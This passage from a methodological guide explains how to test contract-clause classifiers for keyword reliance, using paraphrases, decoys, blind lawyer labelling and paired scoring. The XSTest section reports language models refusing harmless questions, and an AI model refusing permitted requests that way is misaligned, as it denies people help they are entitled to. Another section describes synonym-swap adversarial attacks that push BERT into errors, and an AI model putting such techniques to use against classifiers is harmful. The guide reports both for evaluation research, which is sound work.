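Lawyers are the best source, since they know which changes would alter a clause's effect, but they are expensive. *ACORD* uses a rate of $550 an hour to estimate the cost of its attorney annotation. If a lawyer took 20 minutes to write a set of four versions and two decoys, 100 sets would take about 33 hours and cost roughly $18,000 at that rate. Koreeda and Manning (2021) paid crowd workers an average of $18.31 an hour to annotate contracts for *ContractNLI*, but those workers answered fixed questions using guidelines full of examples, which is easier than drafting clauses.

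Lawyers also tend to reuse the same wording. One who always replaces "indemnify" with "be liable for" will produce 100 clauses that test only one alternative. It helps to use several writers and to limit how often any replacement phrase may appear.

Writers should not check the classifier's answers as they write the test clauses. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that seeing a model's output while editing examples biases the test towards that model's quirks. They allow a brief trial on a few edits to decide which kinds are worth the time. For a clause test, it makes more sense to look at the classifier earlier, when compiling the barred list.

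Paraphrases from real contracts with unusual drafting are the best evidence about the variation the classifier will meet, but they are hard to find. In the invented corpus from the opening section, only 50 of 10,000 clauses are indemnities without the keyword, and no simple search will pick them out. A tester can look under headings such as "Loss payment", or in consumer contracts and plain-language templates. But searching by heading favours clauses with informative headings, and searching with another classifier favours clauses that are easy to recognise. Real clauses also lack a matching control, so the tester has to write one by adding the keyword.

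Language models are a much cheaper way to write paraphrases. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rewording benchmark questions changed the scores of 34 language models. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of 52,935 questions from six standard benchmarks. It refused to paraphrase only 31 questions, usually because explicit language or other content set off its safety mechanisms.

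Lunardi and colleagues' prompt would need changing for contracts. They asked for paraphrases "preserving the original meaning and avoiding negations" but did not bar any words, so a model could easily rewrite "shall indemnify" as "agrees to indemnify". The ban on negations would also exclude useful wording such as "Customer will not have to bear the loss". A prompt for clauses should include the legal effect and barred words from the specification, and an instruction to keep the parties, amounts and conditions. A search for the barred stems can then automatically reject drafts that contain them, but it can't detect a change of meaning. Lunardi and colleagues validated their paraphrases only indirectly and acknowledge that manual checks are still needed.

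When a language model drafts a clause badly, the clause typically sounds right but has a slightly different effect from the one intended. *ACORD* includes a liability cap drafted by a language model and corrected by a lawyer. The draft opened with words that made the cap override any other provision, including its own list of exceptions. It also contained a section that the lawyer had seldom seen in commercial contracts. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but a test writer would still need to check for them. The test may also be unusually easy for a model that classifies paraphrases it wrote itself.

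Back-translation is the oldest automatic method of the four sources. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) translated English sentences into German and back, keeping the five best translations in each direction, for up to 25 candidates per sentence. Human raters judged 94.9% of the 26,897 pairs they saw to be paraphrases. That figure is less encouraging for contracts, because Zhang and colleagues had kept only pairs that shared nearly all their words. Typical changes were moving "in 1953" to the front of a sentence or replacing "formed" with "founded". A good translator may well turn "indemnify" into its German legal equivalent and back into "indemnify". Zhang and colleagues also avoided the method for Quora questions because the translation systems of the time handled them badly, and contracts may pose a similar problem because they are also a specialised kind of text.

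Later paraphrase datasets aim for more variety. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) seeks paraphrases that share as few words as possible, which is closer to what a keyword-free test needs. *ParaFusion* (2024) used a language model to vary both words and syntax. It describes the better part of PAWS as high-quality but narrow in its range of sentence structures.

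For most testers, it is practical to have a language model write several drafts and a lawyer choose and correct them. Testers should report results for real clauses separately, because invented paraphrases may be easier or harder to classify than real ones.

### Why the test needs decoys

A program that labels every clause an indemnity would have 100% recall on a test containing only paraphrases, matching or beating any careful classifier. Adding decoys would reveal the flaw, because the program would label all of them indemnities too.

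The same problem arises in reverse in research on language models that refuse harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions with alarming words, such as "How do I make my wife explode with laughter?" A model that complied with every request would get a perfect score on these, so the researchers also edited them into 200 unsafe questions, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

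| Model | Safe questions fully refused | Unsafe questions fully refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

Mistral 7B did best on the safe questions, but it also refused very few of the unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react to words such as "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence. They suggest that such words appeared mostly in unsafe contexts during Llama 2's safety training, though they couldn't check this because the training data are not public. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are only of historical interest.

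With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of 25 questions (96%) about safe contexts such as video games, but only 28% of those using a word with two meanings. A classifier's errors on decoys may vary as much by type, so a clause test should include several types of decoy.

| Type of decoy | Example | Actual category |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-reference | "Section 9 (Indemnification) continues after this Agreement ends." | Survival |
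| Negation | "Nothing in this Agreement requires Supplier to indemnify Customer." | Depends on the specification |
| Definition | "'Indemnified Party' means Customer and its directors." | Definitions |
| Mention in another clause | "Supplier shall carry professional indemnity insurance of at least $2 million." | Insurance |

Some real clauses can serve as decoys. One of *ACORD*'s examples caps each party's liability, "except with regard to" several matters that include its indemnification obligations. Another example, with "Indemnification" in its heading, belongs to both the liability-cap and indemnification categories. It limits what a sponsor must pay, and its last sentence has the other party indemnify the sponsor for losses above the limit. A classifier would be right to flag this clause as indemnification, though it could look like a decoy.

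Decoys that use negation need the most care. Some labelling schemes put a clause that rules out an indemnity under "indemnity" because that is its subject. The specification must state how to label such clauses before anyone writes the decoys. A negated clause can also create an indemnity through an exception, as in "Neither party shall indemnify the other, except that Supplier shall indemnify Customer against patent claims."

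Koreeda and Manning found that such exceptions are common in non-disclosure agreements. In their example, a contract forbids the recipient to disclose information to anyone "except its employees", which permits disclosure to employees. An exception within the same sentence or list item affected 12% of the contract-statement pairs they examined, and one elsewhere in the contract affected 7%. When the correct answer was the less common one, their best model's accuracy was 77% without a nearby exception and 40% with one. With distant exceptions, accuracy fell from 72% to zero. There were few such cases, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is large enough to justify including exceptions in a clause test.

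They also expected references to definitions to be difficult, but found no effect. However, every example with such a reference had the more common answer, so a model could have done well by always guessing that answer. The result is too weak to justify leaving definitions out.

A fully balanced test also needs clauses that have neither the keyword nor the legal effect. If all the paraphrases are conversational and all the decoys are formal, a classifier could get every one right by treating informal wording as a sign of an indemnity. That classifier would mislabel "If a third party makes a claim against Customer because of Supplier's work, Supplier will tell Customer within five days", which starts exactly like the keyword-free paraphrase but requires only a notification.

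### Small edits, word swaps and templates

The notification clause is an example of a contrast set, the method that Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020. An expert makes a small edit to an existing test example, changing its correct label but leaving most of its surface cues in place. Editing "Supplier shall indemnify Customer" into "Supplier is not required to indemnify Customer" does the same with standard wording. Gardner and colleagues recommend making these edits by hand, because a program that could reliably change an example's correct label would already have to be able to classify examples correctly.

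"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" presents contrast sets for ten datasets, with up to about 1,000 new examples each. Most edits took one to three minutes, but edits to grammatical analyses took about 15. Contract edits would probably take somewhere in between. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test to 84.2% on the edited reviews, and it classified both a review and its edited version correctly 77.8% of the time. Researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited reviews, so the edited reviews were about as easy for people. On Quoref, a dataset about which person or thing a passage refers to, a model's score fell by 15.1 points, but the researchers' own score also fell by 6.8, so part of the model's drop may reflect harder questions rather than a shortcut.

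PAWS, a 2019 dataset, used word order for the same purpose. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but mean different things. Zhang and colleagues generated such pairs by swapping words within a sentence. A language model filtered out unnatural results, and five people then judged whether the two sentences in each remaining pair had the same meaning. Including the pairs made from the translated sentences, the dataset contains 108,463 pairs.

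BERT trained on ordinary Quora question pairs scored 90.5% on other such pairs but only 33.5% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Only 31.3% of these PAWS pairs are true paraphrases, so labeling every pair a paraphrase would have scored almost as well. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's PAWS score to 85.0%. It raised a simple word-count model's score only from 29.0% to 30.0%, because that model's representation captures very little about word order.

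Swapping words is less useful for contract decoys. Changing "Supplier shall indemnify Customer" to "Customer shall indemnify Supplier" reverses the obligation, but the clause is still an indemnity. It becomes a decoy only if the specification says who must indemnify whom. A buyer's lawyers looking for indemnities given by the target company would need that specification, and a classifier that ignored word order would not distinguish the two versions.

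CheckList, the method in *Beyond Accuracy*, organises tests by linguistic ability and by what should happen to the answer. An invariance test edits the text in a way that should not affect the answer, such as by paraphrasing it. A directional test edits the text in a way that should move the answer in a known direction, such as by turning an indemnity into a decoy. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels. To make many examples, the tester writes a template such as "[Party A] will [pay for / cover / make good] any loss that [Party B] suffers", and a program fills in all the combinations.

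These simple examples revealed faults that had not shown up in larger test sets. BERT misclassified 8.5% of film-review sentences containing a negation, but 84.8% of templated sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed on at least 90% of the templated sentences, and RoBERTa on only 7.2%. The position of the negation probably matters more than the change of topic from film reviews, on which the models were trained, to air travel.

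Ribeiro and colleagues also gave 18 people, in three groups of six, two hours to test a model. The group without guidance wrote an average of 5.8 tests per person and found 2.2 significant bugs. The group given a list of linguistic abilities to consider wrote 10.2 tests and found 5.5 bugs. The third group had both the list and templates, which raised the number of examples per test from about 5 to 198, but they found only 6.2 bugs. With groups this small, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 may be due to chance. For someone writing clause tests, a list of rewriting operations and decoy types is probably more useful than a program that multiplies examples.

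Templates also make a test look bigger than it is. A classifier that misses one "make good any loss" clause may miss all 200 that differ only in the names of the parties, and those 200 errors provide little more evidence than one would. Röttger, who had applied the CheckList approach to hate-speech detectors in 2021, avoided this problem in XSTest. He and his colleagues wrote 25 questions of each type by hand, with varied vocabulary and syntax, and in the set for words with double meanings they never tested the same double meaning twice. Clause tests should likewise use each replacement for "indemnify" in a few quite different clauses.

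## Checking that each rewritten clause keeps its category

Suppose a writer rewords "Supplier shall indemnify Customer" as "Supplier will do its best to protect Customer from losses". A classifier that stops labelling the clause an indemnity is right, because Supplier no longer has to cover Customer's losses. If the test still lists the clause as an indemnity, it counts the classifier's correct answer as an error.

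A few paraphrases that have changed category can badly distort the result. If 20 of 100 keyword-free paraphrases are no longer indemnities, a classifier might miss 8 of the 80 real indemnities and correctly leave 18 of the other 20 unflagged. It has missed 10% of the indemnities, but the test counts 26 errors in 100, so mistakes in the rewriting look like keyword reliance. A decoy that accidentally contains an indemnity causes a similar problem, because the test counts a correct flag as a false positive.

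Label preservation is the requirement that a rewritten clause stay in the same category as the original. Research on general text shows that a test can easily violate it.

### Word swaps that changed the meaning

An adversarial attack on a text classifier is a search for small changes to a text that make the classifier err. One common kind replaces words with supposed synonyms, one at a time, until the prediction changes. The inventors of these attacks reported very high success rates and claimed that the altered texts kept their meaning.

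*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) tested whether two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserve the meaning of the texts they change. In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT then switched from "positive" to "negative", which seems to be the right label for the new wording. People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70.

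Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter by requiring much higher similarity scores between the swapped words and between the sentences, and by adding a grammar checker. The average rating rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across five datasets. Some of that drop occurred because the strict similarity threshold also rejected valid rewordings that happened to score low.

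In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks on BERT did not preserve meaning. They ran four attacks on news articles and Yelp reviews. For each attack, crowd workers saw 100 swapped words with some surrounding text and rated on a seven-point scale whether the change kept the meaning. A swap counted as valid if its average rating was above 5 ("somewhat agree").

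| Attack | Source of the replacement words | Success on news articles | Valid swaps | Estimated valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Nearest words in a vector space that pulls synonyms together | 85.0% | 24% | About 4% |
| PWWS | Synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database | 65.0% | 13% | Slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's own predictions for that position | 79.4% | 7% | Under 2% |
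| BAE | BERT's predictions, with a stricter similarity check | 14.3% | 3% | About 1% |

The last column is calculated, because nobody rated whole texts. Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every swap in it was valid, and treated the swaps as independent. If 24% of swaps are valid, a text with three swaps has a 0.24³ chance of being valid, or 1.4%. The researchers concede that the swaps are not independent but argue that the estimate, if anything, overstates how many attacks are valid.

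The 96–99% is also not the share of texts whose correct label changed. The news classifier sorts articles into four topics, and a rewritten article can say something quite different from the original and still be about sport. So some of the attacks that failed the meaning test exposed real mistakes by BERT. Morris and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from early modern English.

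TextFooler compared each new version of a text with the version before it, so the text could drift a long way in small steps. When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original instead, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news articles and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. A clause that has gone through several drafts needs checking against its original for the same reason. They also found that TextFooler's replacement words occurred a median of 18 times in the news training data, compared with 736 for the words they replaced, so unfamiliar vocabulary may explain some of the errors. Training BERT on texts with random swaps of similar words cut TextFooler's success rate to 52.4% on news articles and 29.8% on Yelp.

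In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 words that PWWS had swapped in news articles. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms of some other sense of the word. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" is a valid replacement but "urge" is not. Software, not human raters, sorted the words by sense, so these percentages are approximate. The same problem arises in contracts, where "allocate" can replace "assign" when a supplier assigns engineers to a project, but not when it assigns its rights.

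A common automatic filter for catching bad word swaps converts the original and rewritten sentences to vectors and rejects the rewrite if the vectors are too far apart. In tests, replacing words with antonyms lowered this similarity score about as much as replacing them with synonyms did. That makes the filter nearly useless for contracts, where "Supplier shall bear the loss" and "Customer shall bear the loss" differ by one word but make different parties liable.

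All these texts came from programs that searched for errors, so the failure rates don't carry over to paraphrases a lawyer writes from a specification. The problem for a lawyer is instead that courts disagree about what the replacement words mean.

### When courts disagree about synonyms

"Hold harmless" is the obvious replacement for "indemnify". In *Joy Goodwin Adams v. Tiffany Rudd Atkinson* (2025), the Alabama Supreme Court held that the two meant the same in a family settlement. The settlement required a mother to "indemnify" her two daughters against certain losses. In a separate clause, the daughters agreed to "hold" her "harmless" against a trustee's claims for legal fees. The daughters later sued a bank that had been a trustee and lost, and the bank claimed its legal fees from their mother. She settled and asked her daughters to reimburse her. They replied that "hold harmless" only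 meant they would not hold her responsible themselves.

The trial court dismissed the mother's claim, but the Supreme Court revived it, reasoning that the daughters could not release her from a claim that belonged to the bank. The clause was therefore an indemnity, even though it did not use the word "indemnify". But Mitchell called the holding narrow and accepted that "hold harmless" alone might be only a release in another contract.

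California courts, however, have distinguished "indemnify" from "hold harmless". In *Queen Villas v. TCB* (2007), Presiding Justice Sills wrote that "indemnify" gives a party a right to claim payment, whereas "hold harmless" protects it from the other party's own claim for indemnity. Akin Gump's *What Does “Defend, Indemnify and Hold Harmless” Mean?*, a law firm's guide, lists Ohio, Colorado, Louisiana and Delaware among the states that treat the terms as synonyms. It also describes a minority view that "hold harmless" is the broader promise because it covers potential as well as actual losses. Adams Drafting's *Yet More on “Indemnify” and “Hold Harmless”* recounts a Delaware case in which a party argued that "hold harmless" entitled it to have its expenses paid in advance, but the judge regarded the terms as essentially synonymous.

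"Best efforts" and "reasonable efforts" differ in how much they require of a party. In *Rhodia v Huntsman* (2007), the English High Court considered the British equivalents and suggested that "reasonable endeavours" probably requires a party to take one reasonable course, while "best endeavours" probably requires it to take all of them. American courts have distinguished the two standards less clearly. Swapping one phrase for the other may change what a party has to do, but the clause still obliges it to try.

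A classifier with a category for pari passu clauses should put every version of the clause in it, even though a great deal of money can depend on which version a bond contains. In government bonds, the clause promises that the bonds will rank equally with the issuer's other debts. Some versions say only that the bonds "rank" equally, and others say that the payment obligations do. Argentina's bonds had the second wording, and in 2012 a US appeals court held that Argentina had breached it by paying holders of its restructured bonds while refusing to pay those who had rejected the restructuring. In 2014 the International Capital Market Association published a model clause that keeps the equal ranking but expressly rules out any duty to pay creditors equally.

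### Same category or same legal effect

A paraphrase used to test a classifier must stay in the original clause's category, but it does not need to have exactly the same legal effect. Requiring identical effect would rule out most useful paraphrases. Courts often presume that different words in a contract mean different things, which was part of the reasoning in *Queen Villas*, so a cautious lawyer could object to almost any rewording.

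The specification determines which changes matter. The previous section's specification excludes promises to pay only for one's own breach. The table applies it to rewrites of "Supplier shall indemnify Customer for any losses arising from third-party claims caused by Supplier's work."

| Rewrite | Exact effect | Still an indemnity? |
|---|---|---|
| "If a third party makes a claim against Customer because of Supplier's work, Supplier will pay Customer whatever it loses." | Nearly the same, though the cost of defending the claim may be open to argument | Yes |
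| The same, "but only if Customer reports the claim within 30 days." | Narrower | Yes |
| The same, "but only if Supplier has breached this Agreement." | Narrower | No |
| "If a third party makes a claim against Supplier because of Supplier's work, Supplier will not ask Customer to contribute." | Different | No, it is a release |

The second and third rewrites each add one condition, but only one of them changes the clause's category. Counting changed words or judging how similar two clauses look would not distinguish these rewrites.

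A bare "hold harmless" clause is harder to categorize. It would probably meet the specification under Alabama law, but a California lawyer could read it as only a defensive right. It would fit the broader category "indemnification and hold harmless" in either state. The specification should therefore name the governing law lawyers should assume, and writers should avoid phrases whose category depends on that law. If a system must extract the parties' exact duties, such as whether Argentina must pay all its creditors equally, a paraphrase must also keep the clause's exact effect.

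### Labelling the clauses blind

Lawyers who did not write the clauses should label them. They see one clause at a time, in random order, with standard wording, both kinds of paraphrase and decoys mixed together. Nobody tells them who wrote a clause, what category the writer intended or how the classifier labelled it. They choose from the full list of categories and may pick more than one, or none. Showing the versions of one clause in different sessions makes the lawyers less likely to notice that they are related.

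Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues both argue that asking people whether an original and its paraphrase are similar gets too many yes answers, because people call two texts similar if only a few words differ. Asking a lawyer whether the paraphrase preserves the clause's meaning is better, but it can still produce wrong answers. In an early trial by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning, apparently because both words fit the sentence. The researchers added an explanatory note and a few pairs with obvious answers, and excluded workers who got those pairs wrong. A clause test can include some obvious clauses for the same purpose.

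In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators independently judged 328 paraphrased instructions for AI agents. They did not know which answer would favour the benchmark, and they finished before anyone tested an agent. This procedure is sound, but the researchers kept the nine pairs that were flagged, and since the 328 were a 5% sample, the whole dataset may contain around 180 like them. Removing every bad item requires checking the whole dataset. Clause tests are usually small enough for this. At a minute per clause and the $550 an hour that *ACORD* assumes, two lawyers could each label 400 clauses for about $7,300 in total.

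Lawyers should also record, separately from the category, whether a clause reads like something a drafter might write. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), two validators answered separate questions about meaning and naturalness, since a sentence can read well despite a flipped negation, or be garbled but still understandable. If a validator corrects a clause, the result is a new clause and needs new labels.

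### Measuring agreement

Two lawyers who labelled clauses at random would still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of clauses on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In an invented example, two lawyers label 200 clauses:

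| | Lawyer B: indemnity | Lawyer B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A: indemnity | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Lawyer A: other | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The two lawyers agree on 170 of the 200 clauses, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.85. Lawyer A labels 50% of the clauses "indemnity" and lawyer B labels 55%, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.50 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

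Kappa is misleading when nearly every clause has the same label. Suppose two lawyers label 100 paraphrases and no decoys. Both say "indemnity" for 92, and each rejects four that the other accepts. They agree 92% of the time, but p_e is 0.923, so kappa is slightly below zero. Testers should calculate kappa on the full mixture of paraphrases and decoys, and report the raw agreement with it.

A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right, since two people can share a mistake. *Better Call CLAUSE* reports kappas of 0.97 to 0.99 between three experts in language processing who judged whether altered contracts contained meaningful contradictions. A legal expert had reviewed the types of alteration but did not label these examples, so the figures show that the three applied the same standard, but not that a court would agree with them. The share of the dataset they checked is also unclear.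 The paper gives it as 25%, or 13,275 alterations, but its table lists only 23,955 in total, which would make it 55%.

### Disputed and dropped clauses

If the lawyers agree that a paraphrase no longer belongs in its category, the tester removes it or moves it to the category they chose. If they disagree, a third lawyer can read the clause, or the tester can report disputed clauses separately. Deleting disputed clauses makes the test easier, because they are often the ones furthest from standard wording. If several disputes involve the same question, such as whether a promise not to sue is an indemnity, the specification probably has a gap. The tester should fill it and have every affected clause labelled again. The tester must finish all this before anyone sees the classifier's results, because after that it is too easy to find fault with the clauses the classifier missed.

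The tester should also count what was removed, by type. These figures are invented:

| Type | Written | Category changed | Disputed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword replaced | 100 | 2 | 3 | 95 |
| Control paraphrase | 100 | 3 | 3 | 94 |
| Keyword-free paraphrase | 100 | 12 | 10 | 78 |
| Decoy | 100 | 4 | 6 | 90 |

The keyword-free group has lost 22 clauses and the control group only six, so the two groups no longer match. If the 22 came mostly from long, complicated indemnities, the remaining keyword-free clauses are simpler than the controls, and comparing the groups would understate keyword reliance. The comparison should use only pairs in which both versions kept their category. Counting losses by rewriting operation also helps. If half of the plain-language versions failed, the test provides little evidence of how the classifier handles plain-language contracts.

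### Language models as judges

A language model can check thousands of clauses cheaply. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two to filter reworded questions in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*. Their main study tested whether language models would attend to a person or animal in little danger before saving an object that was about to be damaged. To find out whether the wording of the questions mattered, they had Gemini 3.8 Flash reword all 285. GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash then independently judged whether each rewrite kept the original's meaning, kept the task's constraints, used natural English and really changed the wording. Both models passed 262 of the rewrites on all four criteria, as the filter required.

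Li and colleagues read 50 of the accepted rewrites and found no change of meaning. With a sample that size, the true rate of changed meanings could still be as high as about 6%, or 15 of the 262. The questions were also about everyday scenes, such as a dog and a watercolour in the rain. A model that handles those well may fail to detect that a new condition has turned an indemnity into a promise to pay for one's own breach. GLM 5.3 Flash was also one of the models under test, which a clause test should avoid.

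*Better Call CLAUSE* used Gemini to check altered clauses from real contracts alongside related legal text. It kept an alteration only if Gemini confirmed a meaningful contradiction, and human experts confirmed 98.58% of those they checked. Gemini checked for changes in a clause's effect, whereas a paraphrase filter has to confirm that the category is unchanged.

The number of paraphrases that pass also depends on the judge and its instructions. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), GPT-4.1 accepted 244 of 250 paraphrased social-media profiles and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 230. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded judges' instructions without changing the task and found low consistency between their verdicts. A tester should try several wordings on clauses that lawyers have already labelled, then choose one and keep it for the real filtering.

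The more serious risk for this kind of test is that the judge relies on the same keywords as the classifier. Suppose the classifier misses 40 of 100 valid keyword-free paraphrases. The judge also relies on the word "indemnify" to recognize an indemnity, so it wrongly rejects 30 of those 40 but only five of the other 60. The classifier misses 10 of the remaining 65, so its error rate appears to be 15% instead of 40%, because the judge has removed most of the clauses it misses. A second judge makes this worse if a clause needs approval from both, since either one can reject it.

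None of these studies measured the effect, so its size for contract clauses is unknown, but a tester can limit it. The tester can leave the word "indemnity" out of the judge's instructions and ask who must pay, for whose loss and on what condition. A lawyer can then compare the answers with the specification. The judge should also come from a different model family than the classifier. Most importantly, a lawyer should review the clauses the judge rejects before the tester discards any. If a judge rejected 23 of 285 clauses, as in Li and colleagues' study, a lawyer could reread all 23 in under an hour.

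## Scoring the test and reading the result

Once the lawyers have settled the labels, the tester runs the classifier on every clause. The invented result below comes from 200 sets, each containing one indemnity in four versions and one decoy, plus 200 clauses that have neither the keyword nor an indemnity.

| Clauses | Number | Flagged as indemnities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 200 | 190 | 95% |
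| Keyword replaced | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| Control paraphrase | 200 | 184 | 92% |
| Keyword-free paraphrase | 200 | 112 | 56% |
| Decoy | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Neither keyword nor indemnity | 200 | 8 | 4% |

### Recall and false alarms

The first four percentages are recall, calculated separately for each version. The false-alarm rate is the same calculation for clauses that are not indemnities:

recall for a version = indemnities flagged in that version / all indemnities in that version

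false-alarm rate = decoys flagged / all decoys

Rewording alone lowers recall by 3 points (95 − 92), and replacing the keyword alone lowers it by 30 (95 − 65). Making both changes lowers it by 39 points, 6 more than the sum of the separate drops. The classifier may be relying on the rest of the standard sentence when the keyword is missing, though a 6-point difference could also be due to chance in a test of this size.

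The false-alarm rate is 45%, but the classifier flags only 4% of the clauses in the last row, so the keyword, or something that usually comes with it, probably causes most of the false flags. If the classifier had flagged 45% of those clauses too, the problem would be that it flags too much in general.

Precision and F1 are poor measures here because they depend on how many decoys the tester chose to write. The classifier flags 616 indemnities and 90 decoys, which gives a precision of 87% on those clauses. If the tester had written twice as many decoys and the classifier had flagged the same share of them, precision would be 77%.

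A single average over all the clauses is no better, because it can hide differences between them. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tested whether further training had changed how language models behave. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score did not change, even though two of the seven clearly had.

### Consistency within pairs

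The comparison that matters most is between the control and the keyword-free paraphrase of the same indemnity.

| | Keyword-free right | Keyword-free wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control right | 108 | 76 | 184 |
| Control wrong | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

Consistency is the share of pairs in which the classifier gets both clauses right or both wrong:

consistency = (108 + 12) / 200 = 60%

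The consistency figure adds less information than it seems to. The system classified 184 controls and 112 keyword-free paraphrases correctly, so consistency had to be between 48% and 64%, and most of the inconsistency follows from the drop in recall. The figure also counts the 76 pairs that went from right to wrong the same as the 4 that went from wrong to right.

Consistency is more informative when each clause has several keyword-free paraphrases. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, define a measure for this case, called paraphrastic consistency or P_C. It is the probability that a model gets two paraphrases of the same problem both right or both wrong. If θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, then

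P_C = average of θ² + (1 − θ)² over all problems

Suppose a model is right on 80% of all paraphrases, and each problem has five. If it gets four of the five right on every problem, whether it solves a problem depends on the wording, and P_C is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. If it gets every paraphrase right on four-fifths of the problems and every paraphrase wrong on the rest, the wording never changes the result, and P_C is 100%. For any accuracy A, the lowest possible P_C is 1 − 2A(1 − A).

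The formula overstates consistency in small groups because it allows the same paraphrase to be drawn twice, and a paraphrase always matches itself. With two clauses, a mismatched pair counts as 50% consistent instead of 0%, so the invented result would score 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% instead of 60%. Counting only pairs of different paraphrases fixes this. If the classifier gets k of m paraphrases right, the consistency for that clause is [k(k − 1) + (m − k)(m − k − 1)] / [m(m − 1)], which is 60% for four out of five.

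A highly consistent model can also be inaccurate. On one of Srikanth and colleagues' tasks, a choice between two explanations, a simple word-count model had a P_C of 100% but was right 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. A classifier that never flagged anything would also be perfectly consistent. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) uses a different measure, based on how much a model's accuracy varies across three wordings of a question. On mathematical questions, Mistral 7B scored as more consistent than Llama 3.1 8B but was right 34% of the time, compared with 74% for Llama.

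Inconsistent answers don't prove that a model relies on a shortcut, either. Srikanth and colleagues separated problems that probably contained a giveaway cue from problems that probably didn't. On three datasets, RoBERTa's P_C was 87% to 91% on the problems with likely cues and 84% to 94% on the others. Models evidently change their answers for other reasons too, so a tester who finds inconsistent answers still needs the control paraphrase to tell whether the keyword is responsible.

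### Sets answered entirely correctly

The strictest measure gives credit for a set only if the classifier gets all five clauses right:

share of sets entirely correct = sets with no errors / all sets

Suppose there are 50 such sets, or 25%. Gardner and colleagues apply the same all-or-nothing rule to contrast sets. This scoring is useful because simple strategies get zero. The one-word rule misses every keyword-free paraphrase and flags every decoy. A program that flags everything gets every decoy wrong, and one that flags nothing misses every indemnity.

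However, the score depends heavily on the size of the set. A classifier that was right on 90% of clauses, with errors scattered at random, would get 81% of two-clause sets entirely right but only 59% of five-clause sets. Testers should compare these scores only between classifiers tested on the same sets.

Accuracy also affects the score. In *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, Johnson and Marasović (2023) compare a model's share of fully correct pairs with the share it would get if the same number of right answers fell at random. They recalculated published results for two models that each got about 17.5% of pairs fully correct. One was right on 55% of individual items, and almost any random arrangement would have produced more fully correct pairs. The other was right on 40%, and its share was at least as high as in 98% of random arrangements. The method is only a rough guide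 for a clause test because it assumes that all items are equally difficult, which is plainly false of standard wording and keyword-free paraphrases.

### Uncertainty in the 36-point drop

The drop from control to keyword-free paraphrase is (76 − 4) / 200 = 36 points. Another 200 indemnities would give a slightly different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty from the differences within pairs. If b pairs go from right to wrong, c go from wrong to right, and n is the number of pairs, the standard error is

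√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(80 − 72²/200) / 200 = 7.35 / 200 = 3.7 points

The 95% interval is 36 ± 7.2 points (1.96 standard errors on either side), or about 29 to 43 points. Treating the two groups as unrelated clauses would widen the margin to ±7.8. Pairing often narrows the interval more than this, but here the classifier's answers on the two versions are only weakly correlated.

McNemar's test asks whether the drop could be chance. If the keyword made no difference, the 80 pairs with different answers should split about evenly. They split 76 to 4:

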